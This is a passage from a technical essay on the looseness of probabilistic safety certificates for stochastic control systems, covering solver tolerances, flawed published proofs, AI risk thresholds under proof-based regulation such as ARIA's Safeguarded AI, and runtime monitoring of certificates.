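
On a bounded state space, polynomials of high enough degree can get as close as desired, but the required degree may be far beyond what a solver can handle. Higher degrees also require higher moments of the noise, which engineers often have to estimate from data. This is partly why Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) use only quadratic functions in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*.

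A certificate is also useless if it can't be checked. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which a program found certificates in about two minutes, but the solver meant to verify them hit its six-hour time limit.

The theorems also don't help the additive bound. For systems that eventually escape with probability 1, such as the refrigerator and the random walk, the exact certificate they guarantee is the constant function 1. Over a finite horizon, the escape probability depends on how many steps remain, and no single function of the state with one constant β can match it. If we include the number of remaining steps in the state, the exact escape probability is a valid certificate again, but this is the same as using a separate function for each step.

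### Finding the cause and deciding when to stop

A simulation can show where a certificate loses accuracy, so trying these remedies in turn is wasteful.

1. Fix the controller, the starting states and the horizon, and find a lower limit on the escape probability. Simulation gives a statistical one. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) offers certificates that give a proved one for a finite horizon. If the lower limit is above the permitted risk, no valid certificate can show that the system complies.
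2. Rule out a faulty search by trying a simple function by hand, or a second program with the same template. On the random walk, x² was enough to expose two failed searches.
3. Simulate the system and record the certificate's value along each run. Compare the total slack with the amounts in the table below.
4. Apply the matching remedy, check the new certificate, and compute the limits again.

| Where the slack is | Remedy to try |
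|---|---|
| Value left on runs still safe at the horizon | A separate function for each step, or a growth factor |
| Allowance β that most runs don't use | A separate β_i for each step, or a growth factor |
| Value far above 1 on escaped runs | A template that levels off outside the safe set, such as a piecewise constant barrier |
| Bound falls when the verifier uses smaller cells | Smaller cells, or a logarithmic certificate |

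For x² on the random walk, the gap between the bound and the true probability is 0.151, and about 0.149 of it comes from the function's remaining value on runs that are still safe at step 10. Using a function that falls to 0 inside the safe set at the horizon removes nearly all of the gap. More training or a higher degree would have been the wrong remedy.

How close the limits need to be depends on the decision. If the gambler with 50 units needs a success probability of at least 0.75, the degree-4 search shows in 12 seconds that she has it, since its lower limit is 0.776. It also shows that she would fall short of a requirement of 0.95, because its upper limit is 0.908. The degree-5 limits still don't show whether she meets a requirement of 0.85, so in that case a higher degree would be worth the extra computation.

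## How the gap grows with long horizons and small probabilities

Most of the comparisons so far cover about 10 steps and certified safety probabilities between 0.5 and 0.999. A controller that acts a hundred times a second completes 10 steps in a tenth of a second, and a million steps in under three hours. The toolbox of Mazouz and colleagues defaults to a single step. Rounding also matters more over long horizons. A safety probability printed as 1.00 can correspond to an escape bound of 0.005. If nearly all of that comes from β over 10 steps, the same certificate proves nothing beyond about 2,000 steps.

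### A stable system by hand

Suppose the state halves at every step and then receives normal noise v with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1:

x_(k+1) = x_k / 2 + v_k.

The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the system starts at 0. The figures for this example are hand calculations, not published results.

At each step, the variance of the state falls to a quarter of its value and then gains 0.01. It levels off at 0.01/0.75 = 0.0133, a standard deviation of 0.1155, so the edge of the safe set is 8.66 standard deviations from the centre. The state is outside at any given step with probability at most 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, and summing over 10 steps gives an escape probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With the smaller variance of the early steps included, the sum is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Almost no run is outside at two different steps, so this sum is accurate enough to serve as the reference value.

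For an additive bound, we need the largest expected rise β of each certificate. With x²,

E[(x/2 + v)²] − x² = 0.01 − 0.75x²,

which is largest at x = 0, so β = 0.01. The starting value is 0, and the bound for 10 steps is 0.1.

With x⁴, the expected rise is

0.0003 + 0.015x² − 0.9375x⁴.

It is largest at x² = 0.008, where it equals 0.00036. The bound for 10 steps is 0.0036.

The third certificate is exp(30(x² − 1)), which is 1 at the edge and e⁻³⁰ at the centre. For normal noise with variance σ² and any λ below 1/(2σ²),

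E[exp(λ(m + v)²)] = exp(λm² / (1 − 2λσ²)) / √(1 − 2λσ²).

Setting λ = 30, σ² = 0.01 and m = x/2 gives an expected rise of

e⁻³⁰ × (1.581 exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²)).

The subtracted term grows faster as x moves away from 0, so the rise is again largest at the centre. There, β = 0.581 × e⁻³⁰ = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Adding the starting value of 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to ten times β gives a bound of 6.4 × 10⁻¹³.

The table adds x⁸ and a better-tuned exponential. The last column shows how many steps each certificate can cover if the escape probability must stay below 10⁻⁴.

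| Certificate | β | 10 steps | One million steps | Steps within a limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.1 | Above 1 | None |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 0.0036 | Above 1 | None |
| x⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Above 1 | 19 |
| exp(30(x² − 1)) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 billion |
| exp(35(x² − 1)) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 64 billion |
| True probability | | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² | 21 trillion |

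The certificate x² gives no safety guarantee for horizons of 100 steps or more. Over 10 steps, its looseness ratio is about 3 × 10¹⁵, even though its safety probability of 0.9 compares well with the published benchmarks.

### Smaller probabilities make the ratio worse

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the true escape probability over 10 steps is about 0.00012, while the bound from x² is 0.4, roughly 3,000 times as high. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the bound by a factor of 4 and the true probability by a factor of more than 3 trillion.

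As on the longer program walks, no polynomial certificate of fixed degree can give a bound that falls as fast as the true probability. After one step from 0 the state equals the noise, so the average of B over the noise is at most η + β. If a non-negative polynomial of degree d has a small average over normal noise, its value 1/σ standard deviations away can be at most a constant times (1/σ)^d times that average. But B has to reach 1 at the edge, so the bound can't fall faster than σ^d as the noise shrinks. The true probability falls roughly like exp(−0.375/σ²), which is eventually faster than any power. The exponential certificate has the right shape, but with λ = 30 it accounts for only 30 of the 37.5 units in the true exponent, so the ratio of its bound to the true probability also grows unless λ is retuned.

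However, as on the random walk, the bound from x² must also hold for noise with rare large jumps. Suppose the noise is usually zero, but with probability just under 0.01 it jumps a little more than 1 in either direction. Its standard deviation is still 0.1, and the system escapes within 10 steps with probability 0.096, so the bound of 0.1 is nearly exact. The factor of 10¹⁵ therefore comes from assuming that the noise is normally distributed, which makes large shocks far less likely.

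The assumption of a normal distribution is hard to test 8.66 standard deviations from the centre. If a fault threw the system out of its safe set once in a billion steps, the probability of escape within a million steps would be 0.001, about 200 million times the risk in the normal model. A reference value as small as 10⁻¹² is accurate for the model but may be a poor estimate of a real machine's escape probability.

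### Longer horizons don't always make it worse

The bound from the exponential certificate with λ = 30 is about 18,000 times the true probability over 10 steps and 12,000 times over a million. The ratio falls only slightly because the bound and the true probability each grow by a nearly constant amount per step. For x², the ratio also falls once the bound reaches 1, since the true probability keeps rising while a probability bound can't usefully exceed 1. On the random walk, about 60 per cent of runs escape within 100 steps, so even a bound of 1 is less than twice the true probability.

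For the stable system, the additive form causes almost no looseness over a long horizon. If B(x) is the probability of becoming unsafe within 10 steps, the kind of certificate used earlier for the system with two obstacles, its expected rise is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ from any safe state. The additive bound is then 2.3 times the true probability over 10 steps and within 1 per cent of it over a million steps. On the random walk, by contrast, the additive form loosened the bound by a factor of about 11, because the risk was concentrated in the later steps.

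Finding this B requires the exact recursion, but only for 10 steps. This suggests a way to handle long horizons in systems whose state soon depends little on where they started. The risk can be computed over a short window and then used as the shape of the certificate. The remedies that worked best over 10 steps are less practical here. Using a separate function for each step would require a million functions, and even a growth factor of 1.0001 multiplies the starting value by about e¹⁰⁰ over a million steps.

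A certificate optimised for a short horizon may also be the wrong choice for a long one. The search minimises η + βN, so at N = 10 it may increase β to reduce η. Repeating the search for the longer horizon is better than putting a larger N into the old bound.

### When β is smaller than the solver's error

Proving an escape probability below 10⁻⁴ over a million steps requires β to be below 10⁻¹⁰. Numerical optimisers are usually less accurate than that.

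MOSEK, the solver used for the polynomial barriers, has a default feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁸, according to its *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)*. If it stalls, it multiplies its tolerances by a factor of 1,000 by default, and still declares the solution optimal if it meets the looser tolerances (MOSEK, *Conic Optimization*). The toolbox of Mazouz and colleagues uses HiGHS by default for linear programs, such as those for piecewise constant barriers. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS (*List of options*) and 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi, another widely used solver (*FeasibilityTol*).

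The table shows how much the bound could be too low if the expected-rise condition is wrong by exactly the tolerance.

| Solver | Tolerance | Error over 10 steps | Error over one million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEK, default | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| MOSEK, after a stall | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| HiGHS, default | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Gurobi, default | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The actual error can be larger, because the tolerance applies to each equation separately. A polynomial of degree 4 in one variable has five coefficients, and small errors in all of them can add up at the edge of the safe set.

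Tightening solver tolerances helps only up to a point. The smallest tolerance HiGHS accepts is 10⁻¹⁰, which would use up the entire allowance for β, and Gurobi's minimum is 10⁻⁹. According to MOSEK's manual, much better accuracy than the default is unattainable on most practical problems. HiGHS also treats matrix entries of 10⁻⁹ or less as zero by default. In a piecewise constant barrier, such an entry can be the probability of a rare jump into a dangerous cell. Over a million steps, ignoring one of these jumps could lower the bound by up to 0.001.

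Multiplying the certificate by a large number doesn't avoid the problem. MOSEK accepts a violation of up to ε(1 + ‖b‖), where ε is the tolerance and ‖b‖ is the largest constant on the right-hand side of the equations. Requiring B to be at least 10¹⁰ instead of 1 on unsafe states would raise the permitted violation to about 100.

If B is never lower than −ε, and never lower than 1 − ε on unsafe states, then adding ε to B repairs both conditions and raises the bound by ε only once. An error of ε in the expected-rise condition adds ε to the bound for every step. An analyst can therefore keep the solver's B but discard its β, and recalculate the largest expected rise in exact arithmetic or with rounding that can only increase the result.

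### Certificates that looked valid

Published examples of false certificates come from systems without noise, where a barrier has to separate every trajectory from the unsafe set. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, describe a two-dimensional system for which the program SOSTOOLS reported complete success and no numerical errors. When they plotted the result, some trajectories crossed the barrier towards the unsafe set. In their experience, such failures become more likely as the polynomial's degree and the matrices in the search get larger.

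*Pegasus* (2020), a tool for proving the safety of continuous systems, gives a similar example of a barrier that looks correct in a plot of the region around the initial and unsafe sets. A wider plot shows trajectories escaping across it. *Pegasus* therefore treats every numerical barrier as a candidate, rounds its coefficients and checks the rounded version exactly.

Even small errors in the coefficients can matter. In one example from *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023), the correct relation between a program's variables is y = 2x + r² − r. The solver found these coefficients to within 7 × 10⁻⁸, but also added a term of −4.1 × 10⁻⁹ x². When x is 100,000 and r is 0, that term alone makes y wrong by 41. Rounding the coefficients to simple fractions recovered the correct formula, which an exact check then confirmed.

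An exact check can take a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues use a method with worst-case complexity that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, although it took between 0.2 and 20 seconds on their four examples. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists two alternatives. One is to work out in advance how much precision the solver needs. The other is to solve the whole problem in exact arithmetic, which is feasible only for small problems.

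*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) offers a procedure for solving linear programs that certifies its answer to within an error δ chosen by the user. The paper tests it on a numerically difficult family of linear programs, not on barriers. The procedure could suit piecewise constant barriers because their objective is the whole bound η + βN, so the error δ would apply once to the bound for the full horizon, regardless of the number of steps.

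### An unlimited horizon

Like the refrigerator, the stable system eventually escapes with probability 1. From any safe state, the next shock pushes it out with probability at least 1.5 × 10⁻²³, the chance of a normal shock larger than ten standard deviations. The probability of surviving N steps is therefore at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)^N, which falls to zero as N grows, so a bound of 1 on the probability of ever escaping is exact.

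The average wait is about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 67 million years at a hundred steps a second, so the correct answer for an unlimited horizon is of little use to an engineer. A finite horizon equal to the machine's working life would be more informative.

According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, if the safe set contains a region the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe over an unlimited horizon is the probability of reaching that region without escaping first. If there is no such region, as when normally distributed noise is added at every step, the probability of staying safe is zero.

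A region of this kind can make an unlimited-horizon bound useful, as in the refrigerator example. Suppose that at the end of each hour, if the milk hasn't spoiled, the household finishes it with probability 0.2. Finished milk can't spoil, so "finished" is a safe state that the system never leaves. Solving the two equations for the remaining states gives a 3.9 per cent chance that milk starting on target ever spoils. The exact spoilage probabilities for all the states form a valid certificate.

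Bounded noise can create such a region too. If shocks to the stable system never exceed 0.5 in magnitude, x/2 plus a shock always stays between −1 and 1, so the system never escapes. A certificate that is 0 on the safe set and 1 outside proves this. But replacing normal noise with noise cut off at 0.5 ignores larger shocks, which occur with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The probability of at least one such shock in a million steps is 0.44. Adding the per-step probability over 10 steps bounds the original system's escape probability by 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is tighter than the bound from x², x⁴ or x⁸.

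Useful bounds also exist in some cases outside this division. The gambler who wins slightly more than half of her bets may drift away from ruin forever, because her fortune has no upper limit. In other systems, the noise fades near a resting point. For example, the earlier program that repeatedly doubles or halves a number changes it less as it approaches zero. The probability that the number ever reaches 1 from 1/8 is 1/27, or about 0.037, and the certificate B(x) = x gives an upper bound of 0.125.

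### A mistaken proof of permanent safety

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed a much stronger result for continuous-time systems. Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. According to the theorem, if h changes at an average rate of at least −h throughout the interior, the system stays safe for ever with probability 1.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses ordinary Brownian motion to refute the theorem that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. Brownian motion has an average rate of change of zero, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. But a path that starts at 1 drops below zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, within 100 units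 with probability 0.92, and eventually with probability 1, whereas the theorem gives an escape probability of 0.

The proof divided each path into intervals at the times when h crossed a chosen level, then proved the result one interval at a time. This fails because Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in the instant after first reaching it. The crossing times all coincide, so the proof cannot advance beyond that moment. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues used the false guarantee.

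They also prove a correct version, which uses a function that becomes infinite at the edge, such as 1/h, and limits its average rate of increase. This means that near the edge, h must have an average upward drift of at least about s²/h, where s is the strength of the noise in h. With constant noise, the system can still reach the edge under a drift proportional to 1/√h, even though that drift becomes infinite there. A drift of γs²/h keeps the system away from the edge forever if γ is at least 1/2. The condition based on 1/h requires γ = 1, twice what is necessary.

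A real motor has limited force, so it can't supply such a push if the noise stays equally strong up to the edge. If the noise fades there, a limited force can be enough. For example, when s² equals h, the required drift of s²/(2h) is a constant 1/2. In discrete time, even an unlimited push can't rule out escape under normally distributed noise that doesn't fade, because a single shock can carry the system across the edge before the controller acts again.

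## What loose bounds mean for AI risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a number p that the probability of harm must not exceed. The food inspector's limit on spoiled milk is a simple example. Some researchers want similar limits for AI, and some also want developers to prove that their systems comply. The proof would often be a bound of the kind discussed so far, so its looseness would affect which systems are allowed to operate.

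### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier works out how far the system meets the specification within the world model. For the random walk, the world model is the rule for the next position, the specification is to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps, and the verifier is the program that checks a certificate.

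In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a "permissible set". If the number is an escape probability, the permissible set runs from 0 to p. Dalrymple and colleagues don't choose p. They say collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk criteria, and they mention one possible form, a curve that gives the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size.

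"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Supermartingale certificates and upper limits from a sound interval Markov chain both belong at level 9. The scale doesn't measure tightness, so even the uninformative certificate B = 1 qualifies for that level. If a regulator also sets a limit that the bound must meet, tightness helps determine which systems pass.

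Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because a test can miss a failure. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car with that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even this kind of conclusion can stop being true, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

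### ARIA's programme and where it stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only with a proof that, for every plausible set of starting conditions, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p per cent. The plan leaves p open and gives a figure only in a sample specification, where the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 10⁻⁴. That figure illustrates the notation and isn't a recommended limit. The plan lists barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among the possible proofs.

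In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to train AI models for the gatekeeper, because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The second version of the plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The plan still includes supermartingales in its list of proofs and still leaves the choice of acceptable risk to the people affected. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

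The first area of application for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now cybersecurity. In December 2026 its web page was still inviting proposals for critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. Such a proof typically shows that a certain fault can't occur, so it contains no probability to overestimate. Loose bounds would matter more for some of the later applications that Ammann lists, such as controllers for industrial processes and medical devices.

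No frontier AI system has a published supermartingale bound on its probability of causing harm, so the effect of loose bounds on risk limits for these systems is still hypothetical. Getting a bound would require a formal definition of harm and a model of how users and the rest of the world respond to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both are difficult. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, which the model would have to include. The largest networks with certificates so far have hundreds of neurons and control simple machines. For controllers like these, the effect of loose bounds on risk limits is already a practical question.

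### The limits that exist so far

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold might say that an AI system must not raise the probability of a certain attack by more than a stated amount. A capability threshold requires extra safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

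Current AI rules contain few probabilities. The European Commission released the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary, asks companies to set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and to commit to using them when deciding whether to develop or release a model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these criteria are mostly capability thresholds in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0 per cent on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework gave no probability for any of the risks it listed.

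Proposals from 2026 try to fill the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are still no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too imprecise to enforce consistently. That phrase is commonly used to describe how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected harm and separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. It finds the evidence too thin to support a number for biological weapons.

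Switching to expected harm doesn't remove the problem of loose bounds. If each escape causes the same amount of damage and the bound on the escape probability is ten times too high, the bound on expected harm is also ten times too high.

Koessler and colleagues collect several numerical risk limits from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. A flight controller that acts a hundred times a second takes 360,000 steps an hour, so an additive bound would meet this limit only if its allowance β were below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is more than three million times smaller than MOSEK's default tolerance.

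UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a plant's true risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷. A bound 14 times too high would put the plant in the middle range, and its operator might spend money reducing a risk that was already low enough. If the bound were more than 200 times too high, the plant would appear unacceptable.

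### What looseness does to a limit

A system passes a limit p only if its certified bound is at most p. If the bound is r times the true risk, the true risk must be at most p/r. For example, if the limit is 2 per cent and the bound is ten times the true risk, the system passes only if its true risk is at most 0.2 per cent.

Loose bounds are not easy to correct because r, the ratio of the bound to the true risk, varies between systems. With additive bounds, the best ratio is 1.5 for the refrigerator that starts on target and about 13 for the random walk. Under a limit of 5 per cent, the refrigerator passes with a bound of 3 per cent and the walk fails with a bound of 15.1 per cent, even though the walk's true risk is lower, at 1.16 per cent compared with 2 per cent for the refrigerator.

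Raising the limit to 16 per cent would allow the walk to be approved. It would also admit a refrigerator that may start slightly warm, which has a certified bound of 13 per cent and a true risk of 11.9 per cent, ten times the walk's. The higher limit would no longer guarantee that every approved system has a risk below 5 per cent. Dividing each bound by a typical value of r has the same flaw, because the result would be lower than the true risk for any system with a tighter bound than usual. A regulator who knew the right r for each system would already know its true risk and wouldn't need the certificate.

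The ratio also changes when the same system gets safer. With a limit of 2 per cent, the random walk fails under every certificate in its table of published results, and even the fine grid gives 2.5 per cent. Suppose its designer reduces the noise from a standard deviation of 0.1 until the walk passes. The ratio of 13 suggests that a true risk of about 0.15 per cent would be low enough. The table shows what each type of certificate actually requires, using the best ones found by hand.

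| Rule for counting time | Largest noise that passes | True risk at that noise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant allowance per step | 0.034 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Growth factor, no constant | 0.085 | about 0.3% |
| Separate function for each step | 0.102 | about 1.3% |
| Exact probability | about 0.11 | 2% |

The first row follows from Cantelli's inequality. If the edge is z standard deviations of the final position away from the start, the flat-bottomed barrier gives a bound of 1/(1 + z²). This equals 0.02 when z is 7, and a normally distributed variable almost never goes that far from its mean. By the time the walk meets a 2 per cent limit, the ratio of its bound to the model-checked estimate has grown from 13 to about ten billion. A regulator who set that limit would in effect require a risk of two in a trillion from this developer, and 1.3 per cent from a competitor with a better certificate.

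### When to approve, reject or keep looking

A regulator who has both lower and upper limits on the risk can tell a dangerous system from a loose bound. The table shows what the regulator can conclude from a certificate and those limits. The last column applies these rules to the original random walk, using the best published polynomial (16.1 per cent), the fine grid's upper limit (2.5 per cent) and the lower limit calculated by hand (0.89 per cent).

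| Evidence | What it shows | Decision | Example: the walk with a limit of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate at or below p | The risk is within the limit | Approve; no grid needed | 20% |
| Certificate above p, but upper limit at or below p | The risk is within the limit and the certificate is too loose | Approve on the strength of the upper limit | 5% |
| Lower limit above p | The risk is over the limit | Reject, or change the system | 0.5% |
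| Lower limit at or below p, certificate and upper limit above p | The risk could be on either side | Don't approve yet; get tighter limits | 2% |

All the figures must cover the same controller, starting states and horizon. An upper bound from a sound grid calculation is as good a basis for approval as a certificate, so a rule that accepted only certificates would reject some systems already proved safe enough.

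A regulator should say in advance how it will handle the undecided case, which is the hardest. For the walk with a limit of 2 per cent, the certificate with a separate function for each step gives a bound of 1.78 per cent, so the walk complies. Simulation could also help. If 116 out of 10,000 runs from the worst starting point escaped, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.39 per cent. That would be enough only if the regulator accepts statistical evidence as well as proofs.

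A developer can try a hundred certificates and submit the lowest bound, because each valid certificate proves its bound. Doing the same with simulation estimates would invalidate their stated confidence level.

Koessler and colleagues suggest responses short of a ban when a system exceeds a risk threshold. The company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the decision. These responses suit undecided cases well.

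A published certificate can also be wrong, as the one for the Van der Pol oscillator seems to be, so it makes sense for a regulator to require a few simulated runs even when the certificate passes.

### Are loose bounds a safe kind of error?

The main argument for accepting loose bounds is that they err on the safe side. If the model is right, a system whose risk is above the limit can never pass with a valid certificate, but it might pass with an estimate that is too low. Koessler and colleagues say that a margin of safety is prudent and should be larger when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

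A loose certificate provides a margin, but nobody chose its size. The size depends on the shape of the noise and the skill of whoever searched for the function, and has no connection to how bad an escape would be. Regulators who want a margin can set it directly. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, for example, permits a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ for an accident that kills 10 people and 10⁻⁹ for one that kills 1,000. If the regulator has already lowered p to be cautious, a loose bound adds a second margin.

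Rejecting a safe system also does harm, because people lose its benefits and may go on using something more dangerous. Dalrymple similarly argues in his 2024 plan that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. If proof is optional, developers whose systems keep being rejected will probably stop trying to prove anything.

If proof is compulsory, they have a reason to change the question. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A checked proof makes it hard to adjust the final number, but the developer can still adjust what goes into it. With the flat-bottomed barrier, the random walk would meet the 2 per cent limit after any one of these changes on paper:

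- assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.034 instead of 0.1
- defining the safe set as −2.5 to 2.5 instead of −1 to 1
- covering one step instead of ten.

The walk would be just as risky as before. Loose bounds make such changes more tempting, because even a developer with a safe system may need to make one to meet the risk threshold.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related danger. A measurable stand-in for harm is often easier to specify than harm itself, but a strong optimiser can satisfy the stand-in while the harm still happens. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

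Better oversight can reduce these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues want outsiders to be able to inspect and challenge the specification and the assumptions behind the world model. Koessler and colleagues suggest using more external assessors, or having separate assessors estimate different parts of a risk so that none controls the total. It would also help to fix the safe set, the horizon and the permitted noise assumptions before the search for a certificate begins. Accepting any sound upper limit as evidence would make cheating less tempting, since the owner of a safe system could pass honestly.

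### How US nuclear regulators dealt with conservative calculations

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. In 1974 the United States adopted detailed rules for calculating what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. The metal cladding around the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Applicants had to use evaluation models with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20 per cent more heat from radioactive decay than the standard figures of the time gave.

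In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began allowing applicants to use realistic calculations, known as best estimates, if they also stated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. Applicants could still use the conservative method.

The commission kept the temperature limit but changed the evidence it would accept. A regulator of AI controllers could do the same by keeping the risk threshold p fixed and accepting either a certificate or a sound upper limit from model checking. This seems better than raising p, which would also let through riskier systems with tight certificates.

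The comparison is less helpful for frontier AI. By 1988 engineers could check their calculations against years of experiments on reactor cooling. Koessler and colleagues point out that data on past AI incidents is scarce, so risk estimates depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement. A best estimate with a stated uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty has some basis.

### When the world model is wrong

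Certificates and model checking both calculate the risk within a world model, and neither can detect that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it is right for all N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. Adding the chance of a model error to the certified bound b gives

real risk ≤ b + 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

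Over a long horizon, model error can easily make up most of the total. For the stable system that halves its state at each step, one exponential certificate gave a bound of 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ over a million steps, about 12,000 times the true value. If the model has even a one-in-100-million chance of being wrong at each step, the model-error term in the formula comes to 1 per cent. Replacing the certificate with the exact probability would then barely change the total.

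In the random walk, a small change in the model can matter more than a loose bound. Suppose we replace the normal noise with noise that has the same mean and standard deviation but usually moves the walk down by 0.012 at each step and, with probability 0.0135, moves it up by 0.856. A walk that starts at 0.25 then escapes within 10 steps with probability 0.127, about 11 times the probability with normal noise.

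| Method | Upper limit under normal noise | Still valid with rare jumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-bottomed barrier | 15.1% | Yes |
| Fine grid | 2.5% | No |
| Separate function for each step | 1.78% | No |

With a limit of 2 per cent, the tightest method would approve a walk whose real risk is 12.7 per cent. The flat-bottomed barrier, whose bound also covers noise with rare jumps, would reject it. For this noise, the bound is too high by a factor of only 1.2. Some of the apparent looseness under one model is therefore protection in case a different model is correct. This protection covers only certain errors, and the flat-bottomed barrier's bound could also fail if the standard deviation were larger than assumed.

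It is better to choose protection against model error openly. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the verifier must then cover them all. A regulator who doubts that the noise is normal could require a bound that holds for any noise with the stated standard deviation, and would compare it with the highest risk under any distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that other people can at least examine those assumptions when the model is explicit.

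Some errors will show up only when the system is running. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that watches the certificate's value and bets that it will rise by more than the proof allows. While the condition on expected change holds, the bets can't make money on average. If the monitor starts with 1 unit of money and sounds an alarm when it has 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This follows from Ville's inequality, which the basic certificate also relies on.

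In one example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step with probability 3/4, or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. At the largest stake the method permits, the monitor multiplies its money by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a forward step. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 1/2, the monitor's money grows by about 15 per cent per step in the long run, so it would typically reach 100 times its starting amount after about 34 steps.

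The method limits the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect every error in time. A robot that gradually slips more often gives the monitor plenty of evidence. But in the walk with rare jumps, the monitor would record only small downward steps until the jump that causes the escape.
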